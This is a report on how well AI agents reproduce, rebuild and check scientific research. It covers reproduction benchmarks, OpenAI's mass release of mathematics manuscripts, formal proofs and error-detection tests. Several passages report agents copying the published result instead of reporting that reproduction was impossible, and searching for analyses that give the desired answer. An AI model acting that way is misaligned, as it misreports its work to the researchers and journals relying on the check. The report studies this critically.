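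Agents that do well on CORE-Bench may do worse on researchers' own archives, which are messier than the highly standardized repository CORE-Bench takes its papers from. Alizadeh and colleagues built a test from 54 social science papers whose files often had missing software packages or pointed to folders on the author's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed 93.4% of the 221 tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%, although it had scored 97.4% on the revised CORE-Bench with the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

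Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that they had reproduced themselves, apart from ten tasks where data or code was missing. If a journal used an agent to check papers, a wrong answer on any of the other tasks would therefore be a false alarm. Suppose a journal checks 1,000 papers, of which 150 can't be reproduced, roughly the rate in the Institute for Replication's sample. If the agent catches all 150 but also fails to reproduce 22% of the other 850, it will raise 337 alarms, and only 45% of them will be real. Repeated runs could cheaply remove some of the false alarms, but a person would probably have to examine the rest.

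The agent's confidence would not help that person decide where to look. Nadgir and colleagues asked five versions of Codex how sure they were of their answers. The agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

An agent can also hide a problem if it knows the expected answer. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper to the files, overall accuracy rose slightly. But ten tasks had missing data or code, so the correct response was that reproduction was impossible. On those tasks, Claude Code's accuracy dropped from 100% to 63.3% and Codex's from 100% to 90%, as the agents tended to take the number from the paper instead. Prompts that stressed agreement with the published results could also lead agents to search for an analysis that gave the desired answer. Ten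 tasks is a small sample, but the risk is easy to avoid by withholding the published results until the agent has finished.

People who work with current agents seem to save time, unlike the assisted teams of 2024. In a small randomized experiment with 20 papers in machine learning and social science, Nadgir and colleagues found that working with an agent more than halved the time a reproduction took. The true saving may be larger, because a fifth of the people working alone had not finished by the three-hour limit, while everyone working with an agent had.

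### Rebuilding a missing analysis

When authors share their data but not their code, an agent has to write its own code from the paper's description of the analysis. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested this on 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had already reproduced. One AI model extracted the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the methods, the empty tables and the data, and wrote code to fill in the tables. A program compared each number with the original. The researchers withheld the results because agents in early versions of the experiment had often copied them.

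The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, got the direction of the effect right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original study's 95% confidence intervals. But no agent earned the top grade, which required nearly matching the published numbers, on more than about a quarter of the tables or a fifth of the papers.

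Many of the discrepancies came from the papers rather than the agents. In one case, the authors had not explained which number in the dataset stood for the Democratic Party. One agent assumed 100, and another correctly assumed 200. Kohler and colleagues used an AI model to trace the causes of the discrepancies, and the largest group was incomplete or inaccurate descriptions in the papers. This breakdown is approximate, because human reviewers confirmed 33 of the 49 causes they checked.

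A mismatch is therefore poor evidence that the original finding is wrong. All 48 papers had already passed a reproduction with the authors' own code, so few if any of the mismatches could have arisen because the original results didn't follow from the data. Repeated runs of the same agent also disagreed. In 25–32% of comparisons between runs, the two estimates differed by more than 1.96 of the original study's standard errors, about the distance from an estimate to the edge of its 95% confidence interval.

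This kind of agent may be more useful for finding incomplete methods sections. If several agents make different assumptions about the same step, the authors probably need to explain it. A journal could run this test before publication, while the authors are still available and have a reason to answer.

Agents did much worse on an older test in astronomy. *ReplicationBench* (2025) asked them to repeat the main analyses of astrophysics papers, and the best models scored below 20%. That score is probably out of date, given how much agents improved on CORE-Bench between 2025 and 2026.

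### Gathering new data

Some replications need no new experiment. SCORE's researchers retested 66 papers with existing data, and much of the work was finding and analyzing a suitable dataset, which an agent could in principle do. In ReplicatorBench, a 2026 test that Kohler and colleagues describe, agents must find new data and use it to test a published claim. In at least one version, the agent can see the original paper and its results, which could influence its analysis.

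Agents can also produce new data when the whole experiment runs on a computer, as in much of machine learning. PaperBench tests whether they can rebuild and run the experiments in papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference. Alizadeh and colleagues report that in the original tests, the best agent scored 27% and human experts scored 41%. Those agents were much weaker than the ones that now get near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench, so the 27% is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. Computing costs may become the main obstacle, since repeating the training of a large model is expensive no matter who does it.

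For experiments on people, animals or cells, an agent can write the plan and analyze the results, but somebody still has to recruit the volunteers or do the laboratory work. SCORE needed newly collected data for 98 of its 164 papers. An AI system that writes many papers about such experiments could therefore make far more claims than laboratories can test. Faster analysis would not have been enough to complete most of the 143 cancer experiments that researchers planned to repeat but never finished, because the team also needed working materials, detailed protocols and answers from the original authors.

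## Cases in which AI-produced research was checked in public

Some AI-produced research has already been checked in public, and the best-documented cases are in mathematics. Mathematics is well suited to checking after publication because a paper normally contains its whole argument, so an expert can look for errors without asking the authors for data or repeating an experiment.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

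On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub that were written by an internal AI model and reported progress on 372 open problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other fields. Within 24 hours, the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

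The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about Weil classes, which mathematicians use to test the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

A simplified example shows how a wrong sign can spread. Suppose the first paper constructs a new object by dividing by *a* + *b*, which can't be zero because both numbers are positive. If the correct formula is *a* − *b*, the divisor is zero whenever *a* and *b* are equal, and the construction fails. Two later papers that start from the object are then unsupported, even if all their own steps are correct. Someone who read only those two papers could easily miss the problem.

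OpenAI attached a note to each withdrawn manuscript explaining the gap, which is more than IEEE provides for most of its retractions. It also revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements of results, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. A spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and would withdraw whatever it couldn't repair.

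It is unclear from that statement whether an outside reader or OpenAI found the sign error. If OpenAI found it, the case is evidence of fast action but not of detection by the public.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics, so this share is not alarming, but it isn't reassuring either, because it covers only the first day or so. Nobody could have read more than a small part of the 722 manuscripts by then, and an expert may need weeks to find a subtle error in a long proof.

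Other results in the release also depended on one another. One 62-page manuscript deals with a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the release, neither of which anyone had confirmed by October 10, according to Leech and colleagues. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being correct, and the chances were independent, the final result would have only an 86% chance of a sound proof. These links can also help readers decide what to check first, since an error in a paper that several others rely on affects the most results.

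How OpenAI selected the results also affects how many are likely to be wrong. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. Suppose the model wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 1,000 of the problems, and OpenAI's internal checks caught 98% of them. The other 20 would have been released, making up about 5% of the 372 results. The true numbers could be much better or worse. Outsiders can't easily estimate them, because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

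### What a formal proof settles

Some of the manuscripts came with formal proofs, which are much stronger evidence than the others had. A formal proof is a mathematical proof written so that a program can check every step. Lean is the most widely used system for writing formal proofs of new mathematics. The author states the theorem in a precise language, then writes the proof. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results already proved. If a step depends on a wrong sign, the check fails.

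OpenAI had formal proofs for the main results of 300 (about 42%) of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge. The other 419 still needed expert readers to check the reasoning.

The three withdrawn manuscripts almost certainly had no complete formal proofs of their main results. Unless the formal proofs were of different statements from those in the papers, the theorems would have held despite the mistake in the text, and OpenAI could have repaired the written arguments from the formal proofs.

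A reader still has to check, above all, that the formal statement matches the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every positive even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly wrote "less than 2" in the formal version, the statement would be trivially true, because no positive even number is less than 2, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

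Lean's conventions can also surprise mathematicians new to them. For example, its standard library defines division by zero as zero, and subtraction on the natural numbers gives zero whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. A formula copied from a paper can therefore mean something slightly different in Lean. Leech and colleagues reported that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the claims in the manuscripts.

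Comparing the two is usually far less work than checking the proof. In one of the most important results, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the zeta function already defined in Lean's standard library. Leech and colleagues thought so short a statement left little room for trickery. Someone outside OpenAI also repeated the computer check. A mathematician can therefore find out whether the theorem is true by reading the nine lines and the definitions behind them, rather than the whole paper.

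Some results take longer to state. If the library doesn't yet define the objects in a theorem, the author has to add the definitions, and readers must check those too, because a mistake in one can change what the theorem means.

Readers also need to know what a formal proof assumes. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, then treats the step as true and gives a warning. A theorem can also list an unproved result among its conditions. For example, Lean would have accepted a correct proof that the conclusion of a dependent paper followed if the faulty construction existed, but that proof would not have established the conclusion. Lean can list the axioms and any "sorry" that a theorem relies on, but a person has to notice a questionable condition in the statement itself.

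A formal proof does not show whether a result is new, as the newsletter writer mvidmar pointed out about an earlier OpenAI release of ten results in August 2026. Lean had verified every step of those proofs, but this did not show whether somebody else had already published the same arguments. For that release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described the arguments as the model's work but accepted responsibility for their correctness, which gives critics someone to hold accountable.

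In August, all ten results had formal proofs. Two months later, OpenAI released dozens of times as many manuscripts, and 42% of them had formal proofs. The company was evidently willing to publish results before it had formal proofs, so the share may well rise as it or others add proofs to manuscripts already online.

### The work left for mathematicians

The October release drew unusual attention from experts. More than three dozen mathematicians reacted to it in The Verge's reporting, using words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". Checking the results takes much longer than reacting to them, and according to the headline, making sense of them would take years.

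Some mathematicians objected to the work the release left them. On October 7, a group that was formed to protect human mathematics from AI complained that mathematicians had not asked for these manuscripts. It called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the statement, 金融界 reported. If many experts followed the group's advice, fewer of the manuscripts would be checked.

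In *oai-math-revised*, a guest post on Tao's blog on October 24, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced a public repository for improving the manuscripts. They said the originals were sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations. Anyone from students to professors could contribute, and the organizers asked for volunteers to review changes in each field.

If a paper is so unclearly written that an expert needs a week to work out what its argument means, fewer experts will get as far as looking for a mistake. Missing citations make it harder to tell whether a result is new. Rewriting a manuscript may expose errors, because the person doing it has to understand each step.

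OpenAI then changed how it released results. On October 26, it announced three more, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain hard computing problems take to solve. This time it had already handed the work to expert "shepherds" to complete, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. That gives each result at least one expert reader, which an open repository does not guarantee, but finding shepherds is much easier for three results than for 372.

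### The Erdős claims of October 2025

A year earlier, mathematicians had corrected a different kind of error. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind thousands of questions, many of which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and had partial results on 11 others. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, which many readers took to mean that GPT-5 had produced new proofs.

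GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the Erdős problems, and Bloom objected in public that Weil's post misrepresented this. Bloom marked a problem "open" on his site when he didn't know of a solution, though someone might already have solved it (Particle.news, *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*). Weil had deleted the post by October 19, when Ha (2025) covered the dispute in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*.

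A formal proof would not have caught the mistake, because the mathematics was never in question. Catching it required knowing exactly what the website's labels meant. Bloom was the obvious person to check the claim because it was about his own site, but few research claims have such an obvious person to check them.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, accused the model of copying answers from the internet and presenting them as its own. That seems unfair, since people at OpenAI chose the misleading word "unsolved". Mathematicians including Tao saw a use for AI in finding solutions that specialists had overlooked.

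AI has since solved problems from Erdős's list that were still open. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model and reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. Experts who want to build on a result have strong reason to read it closely, so a famous problem tends to attract good checkers whether or not the proof is right.

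### First Proof

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof. They gave AI systems a week to solve ten research problems, according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The organizers had already solved the problems. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model, and mathematicians criticized the published attempts in detail in online forums.

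OpenAI at first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. By February 20, when it published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it had concluded that the proof was wrong. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI still believed that at least five of the ten attempts were probably right, and several others remained under review.

The correction took about a week, under more favorable conditions than a normal paper has. Each problem came from an expert who already knew a solution and had good reason to read the attempts, and the organizers had invited the public to compare results. OpenAI's own confidence had been a poor guide to whether the proof was correct, and the company acknowledged that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

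For a second round, between March and June, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and had 30 expert mathematicians help grade the answers, instead of relying on online forums. This arrangement resembles the journal clubs that wrote longer and more critical comments on preprints than other readers did. It also takes a lot of expert time, with three mathematicians for each problem. At that ratio, the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would require more than 1,100 mathematicians, although each grader in the challenge may have read several systems' answers.

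### Why the corrections were fast

These corrections took between a day and about a week, while a typical retraction takes about 21 months. The comparison makes AI-produced research look better than it should, because the corrected items were two sets of manuscripts that no journal had published and a social media post. A company can take down its own work in minutes, but a journal has to investigate before it retracts a paper.

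Having a single owner made a large difference, because OpenAI controlled all the manuscripts and had no co-authors to consult. A wrong proof embarrassed the company, but leaving it online after mathematicians knew it was wrong would have been worse. Academics and paper mill customers don't have the same reason to act quickly. An academic who admits an error may lose a grant or a promotion, and a paper mill customer may not know how to answer a question about the paper.

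The disputes were also unusually easy to settle. Once someone points out a wrong sign, another expert can verify it from the text alone. It is similarly easy to tell whether an earlier paper already solved a problem once someone finds that paper. A failed replication is much harder to interpret. Mathematical disputes can also last a long time, but usually because a proof is hard to follow, and a formal proof can often settle them.

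Of these advantages, fame is the one that other AI-produced research is least likely to share. OpenAI is one of the world's best-known companies, and its claims were about problems that specialists had cared about for years. Nobody might have read an obscure manuscript with the same wrong sign.

The cases also overrepresent successful corrections, because journalists can write about an error in a famous result only when someone catches it. The cases can show that rapid correction is possible, but not how often it happens. To measure the detection rate for the October release, experts would have to audit a random sample of the manuscripts without formal proofs.

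### Papers that few people check

Formulaic health studies have far fewer expert readers. Many use NHANES, a large US survey whose data on health, diet and blood tests are free to download. The author picks one factor, such as a substance in the blood, and one disease, and reports that the two are related. Changing the factor or the disease produces another paper with nearly the same text.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers of this kind and found 341 from the previous decade. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by early October. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools. The team suspected that paper mills were involved but could not show which papers AI had helped to write.

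The main statistical problem is the number of possible combinations. If researchers test 100 unrelated factors against depression, about five will look significant by chance. Someone who reads only one of the resulting papers can't tell how many other tests researchers ran. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple tests to 28 papers that each linked a single factor to depression, and only 13 of the associations remained significant. The other 15 may still be true, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the papers suggest.

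This flaw is hard to find in any one paper, because each analysis may be correct on its own terms. Readers can see it only by collecting the papers and analyzing them together, much as Byrne noticed a paper mill's template by comparing several cancer studies. There is also no particular expert waiting to read each paper on a new pairing of a nutrient and a disease.

Automated research systems choose an idea, run experiments on a computer and write up the results with little human help. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested an early one from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Coding errors caused 42% of its experiments to fail, and others gave flawed or misleading results. Its papers cited a median of five sources, and some contained invented numbers. The system also presented well-known techniques as new.

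These error rates are out of date because AI agents have since become much better at writing and running code. A system built in late 2026 should fail far less often. The evaluators' method is still relevant. They ran the system themselves and could compare its papers with its code and output. A reader who has only the finished paper usually can't tell that a number in a table didn't come from any experiment. Publishing the code and logs with every paper from such a system would let other people, or an AI agent, make the same comparison.

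Copied ideas are harder to find even with full access. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search specifically for earlier work that matched the content of 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased the methods of existing work or borrowed heavily from it, without credit. The researchers whose work was reused confirmed the overlap. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly on these cases because the documents reused ideas rather than wording.

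## Controlled tests of AI systems that read papers for errors

Most papers never get a critical reader. An AI system can read one for well under a dollar, so such systems could check many more papers, but this would help only if they found a large share of the errors and most of their reports were right. Researchers measure this by giving AI systems papers known to contain an error.

### Two ways to build a test

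In one design, researchers take a paper they believe is sound, plant an error in it and see whether the AI system finds the error. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early example, in which Liu and Shah altered 13 computer science papers and language models found the error in seven. The other design uses real errors, usually from papers the authors later corrected or withdrew.

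Researchers who plant errors in papers know exactly where each error is, can produce hundreds of them, and can use papers too recent to be in a model's training data. This makes it easy to compare AI systems or see which kinds of error they miss.

But a planted change may not be a real error. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid. Planted errors may also differ from the ones scientists make. Language models usually write them, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that these models may favor mistakes that other language models notice easily. Even if each error is realistic, the mix may not be. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. The original paper may also have had errors of its own, and if an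 AI system reports one, automatic scoring will count it as a false alarm, according to *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026).

The real errors in these tests mattered enough for someone to correct them. But the tests include only errors that people were able to find. If human readers tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, the tests will contain few examples of it, so a high score doesn't show that AI would catch what people overlook.

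A model's training data may also include the retraction notice or a PubPeer discussion, which would reveal the answer. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention. The models identified only 12–18% of them as retracted, and their explanations were often wrong. Memorization may therefore be a smaller problem than it seems, although larger models may memorize more and a system with web access could look up the notice.

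Both designs usually leave out errors that a reader can't detect from the paper alone. Finding a bug that is visible only in the code is a task for an agent that reruns the analysis. A high score on these tests also would not show that an AI system can recognize carefully invented data.

### Planted errors

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 713 planted errors, each meant to invalidate one of a paper's claims. The researchers started with 623 papers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2025. A language model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5, listed each paper's main claims and rewrote one or more passages to undermine each claim. The same model then tried to find the error in the altered paper, and the researchers discarded any error it found. After this step and earlier filters, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT 5's remained. People who checked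 59 errors from each model judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT 5's to be valid.

Five models then read the altered papers as PDFs and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, with the most serious first. A model got credit if any listed passage matched the planted error, and it didn't have to explain what was wrong. GPT 5 did best, listing the error in 39.1% of the papers but ranking it first in only 9.0%. The other models listed it in 19.8% to 35.2%. GPT 5 typically listed nine passages, so even when it succeeded, a reader would usually have had several irrelevant ones to check.

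These scores probably understate how well the models would have done on ordinary errors, because Xi and colleagues had removed the easy ones. The models are also more than a year old. Three tests from 2026 used newer models, including one by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, who planted 357 errors in 30 papers. The best system in each test found most of the errors:

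| Test | Papers | Best system | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24, in eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 10, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15, astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% |

OpenAIReview, a free tool from the University of Chicago, checks a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with programs that check algebra and arithmetic. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the best models, so current systems probably find more errors than it did.

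Detection rates varied widely by type of error. OpenAIReview found 85% of the planted flaws in experiments and their analysis, but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign. OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts in October because of an error of that kind. GPT-5.5 found 76% of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers and 91% of those in machine learning papers. Some of those errors were blatant, such as an equation whose units could not match, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

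Citations of real sources that don't support the claim were harder to find. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found only 18% of the planted ones. Skepthical found 47%, probably because it has to retrieve and read the sources behind each important claim. Claude Code, which could have downloaded the same sources but never did, found 27%. In machine learning, Skepthical had no advantage. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is because the models had already learned that literature well.

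AI systems also have trouble noticing what is missing. In Litvak's test, some of the planted errors were deletions, such as removing a sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of these removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors reported only the results that worked.

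Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found much lower rates with two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. The test used 145 errors planted in 55 machine learning papers, all checked to ensure a reader could detect them. Given an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. A one-sentence instruction to check the paper's statements against its results raised this to 22.2%.

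Performance depended heavily on the model and the type of error. With only the text of the papers, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant when its p-value was 0.08, while Qwen2.5-VL found 28%. Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numbers in the abstract or introduction that contradicted the results, and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Neither model found any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls as a model gets deeper when the paper's tables show it rising. The models found fewer errors overall when given the figures as well as the text.

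These results are a poor guide to the best current systems. OpenAIReview, for example, scored 85% for experimental flaws, a category that includes misinterpreted results. But models still differ widely. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report on each astrophysics paper, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With detailed instructions, Gemini's rate tripled. A journal that adopted an AI checker would therefore need to test the exact combination of model and instructions it planned to use.

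### Errors from real papers

Son, Hong and colleagues introduced SPOT, a test based on real errors, in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025). They collected PubPeer discussions and authors' comments on papers withdrawn from arXiv. They kept only papers from 2024 onward in which the error was visible in the paper itself and the authors had admitted it. This reduced about 27,000 candidates to 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 had led to a correction and 32 to a retraction. The most common errors were faulty equations or proofs (37) and duplicated images (27). Requiring an admission made the errors certain, but it excluded every case in which the authors defended their work.

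The first results, from May 2025, were poor. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. The next-best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10.1% with a precision of 3.1%. The scoring counted any report that didn't match a listed error as a false alarm, even if it was correct. But experts who examined the reports on a few of the papers found only one genuine error missing from the list, a wrong unit. One false alarm was o3's report that a chemistry paper gave two contradictory concentrations for an acid. One was the concentration before mixing and the other was in the final mixture.

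Those scores are now out of date. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer systems on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, which contain 29 faulty equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

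The tool divides a paper into sections by theme and assigns more computing time to the difficult ones. Separate AI agents then examine each section, with access to the whole paper. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch invented theorems or references. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about maps between mathematical spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

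The improvement since 2025 is smaller than it looks. Jayaram and colleagues list o3's 21.1% beside their own results but warn that the numbers aren't directly comparable, because SPOT's grader was stricter than theirs, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The 21.1% also covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images. In four attempts, o3 found none of the duplicated images but 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. Newer models may also have seen some of the withdrawal notices in training, since the papers date back to 2024.

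Comparing the tool with the single call is fairer because both used the same model, papers and grader. There were only 29 errors, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points, but a gap of ten errors is unlikely to be luck.

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that a single AI check of every submission to arXiv would have caught more than half of these errors before the papers appeared. That assumes the authors would have recognized the correct warning among any false ones, and the study does not report what share of the warnings in this test were correct.

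It does include a survey of authors who tried earlier versions of the tool before submitting papers to two computer science conferences. At ICML, a machine learning conference, 35% of the 733 respondents said the tool had found a substantial gap in their theory, defined as one that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, 12% of 124 respondents said so. Only 65% of the ICML respondents and 56% of the STOC respondents rated its feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond, so these figures may be too favorable.

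### False alarms

A system can find almost every error by reporting errors in almost every paper. Thelwall gave three open models the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight journals, asked whether each article contained "clear errors" in its research methods, and told the models not to mention any they were unsure about. Google's Gemma 3 reported clear errors in 97% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the journal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS reported them in 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek R1 in 58% to 86% of those for which it gave a usable answer.

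The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal. Thelwall checked the claims for 30 articles by hand and found that some were wrong and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two claims described a plausible problem with the methods, and both were too complex to settle. The models are small by current standards, and published articles may well contain many minor errors. But editors can't use a warning that appears on nearly every article to decide which ones to investigate.

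Suppose that 20 of 1,000 papers have a serious flaw. A system that flags 97% of flawed papers and 97% of sound ones will catch about 19 of the 20. But about 950 of its 970 flags will be wrong, so an editor who investigates the flagged papers will do no better than one who picks papers at random.

Even a good error-checking system can have low precision, the share of flagged papers that are actually flawed, if serious flaws are rare. Suppose a system flags 80% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones. In a test of 1,000 papers, half of them flawed, it correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 50, for a precision of 89%. If only 20 of the 1,000 papers are flawed, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 98, and its precision falls to 14%. A test with a larger share of flawed papers than the literature can therefore greatly overstate the precision a system would have in practice.

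Tests with planted errors can give a misleading picture of how well a program works on real papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program of the same name that found 67 of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors without a false alarm. The researchers then ran all of its checks on real papers and had an AI model judge the top findings for each paper. The model rated 60% of these findings false, 14% true and the rest uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from references without an identifier, because the program had to search for them by title and often failed to find works that exist.

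Running a system several times, or combining several systems, may find errors that a single run misses, but it also adds false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten problems per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one. After ten runs, someone has to read about 100 reported problems to find one critical error. Litvak's 93% for all systems combined doesn't account for false alarms, because the test didn't measure them. GPT-5.5 alone made more than 50 comments per paper, and each paper had ten planted errors.

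Some of the newest systems are much more precise. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their systems on the original papers, without planted errors, and checked whether the reported problems were real. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reports were clearly false. For Skepthical, which also had a high detection rate, the figures were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. The true rates may be higher, because other AI models and automatic checks did most of the judging and ambiguous reports didn't count as false.

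Reports of mathematical errors were the exception. Among the leading systems, 30% of these reports were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. This limits how much such systems could help with the 419 OpenAI manuscripts that had no formal proofs of their main results. One possible improvement is to split a proof into small steps, state the assumptions and conclusion of each, and have a model check them separately. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tried this on 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the authors had later corrected. This method found more of the errors than having a model check the whole proof, and it produced fewer reports that matched no known error.

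Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured the precision of AI reviews in other fields. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, some made by AI systems and some by the papers' original reviewers. The scientists considered 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's, compared with 92% for the original reviewer they rated best on each paper and 79% for the one they rated worst. The AI systems could make at most five criticisms per paper, which probably raised their percentages because they could leave out weaker criticisms.

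A correct criticism may still be too minor to justify a correction. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that found 60% of 90 planted errors. On 60 real papers, it reported 316 possible mistakes. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83% precision) but considered only 86 substantive, so the precision was 27% for an editor interested only in substantive mistakes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) observes that models tend to confuse important errors in mathematics with harmless typos, because either may involve only a couple of symbols.

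## Automated checkers at work on the published literature

Researchers have already run automated checkers on large numbers of published papers. People had to find out afterwards which flags were right, because the errors weren't known in advance as they are in a controlled test. Authors could also object to the flags in public.

### How statcheck recalculates a p-value

statcheck is a free program that looks for p-values that don't match the numbers reported with them. Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a format set by the American Psychological Association, such as "F(1, 7) = 3.74, p = .035". F is the test statistic, which compares the effect with the random variation in the data. The numbers in brackets, the degrees of freedom, depend on the number of groups and participants. Together they determine the p-value, so the program can recalculate it without the original data.

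In this example, the recalculated p-value is .094, so if the other numbers are right, the result is not significant at the usual .05 threshold. statcheck marks such a case as a gross inconsistency because the mistake changes the conclusion. It also allows for rounding. For example, t(28) = 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, but the 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives .0498, so the program accepts "p < .05".

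In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight sources, mostly leading psychology journals. Statcheck could read test results in 16,695 of them. About half of these had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant, perhaps because authors are more likely to double-check disappointing results.

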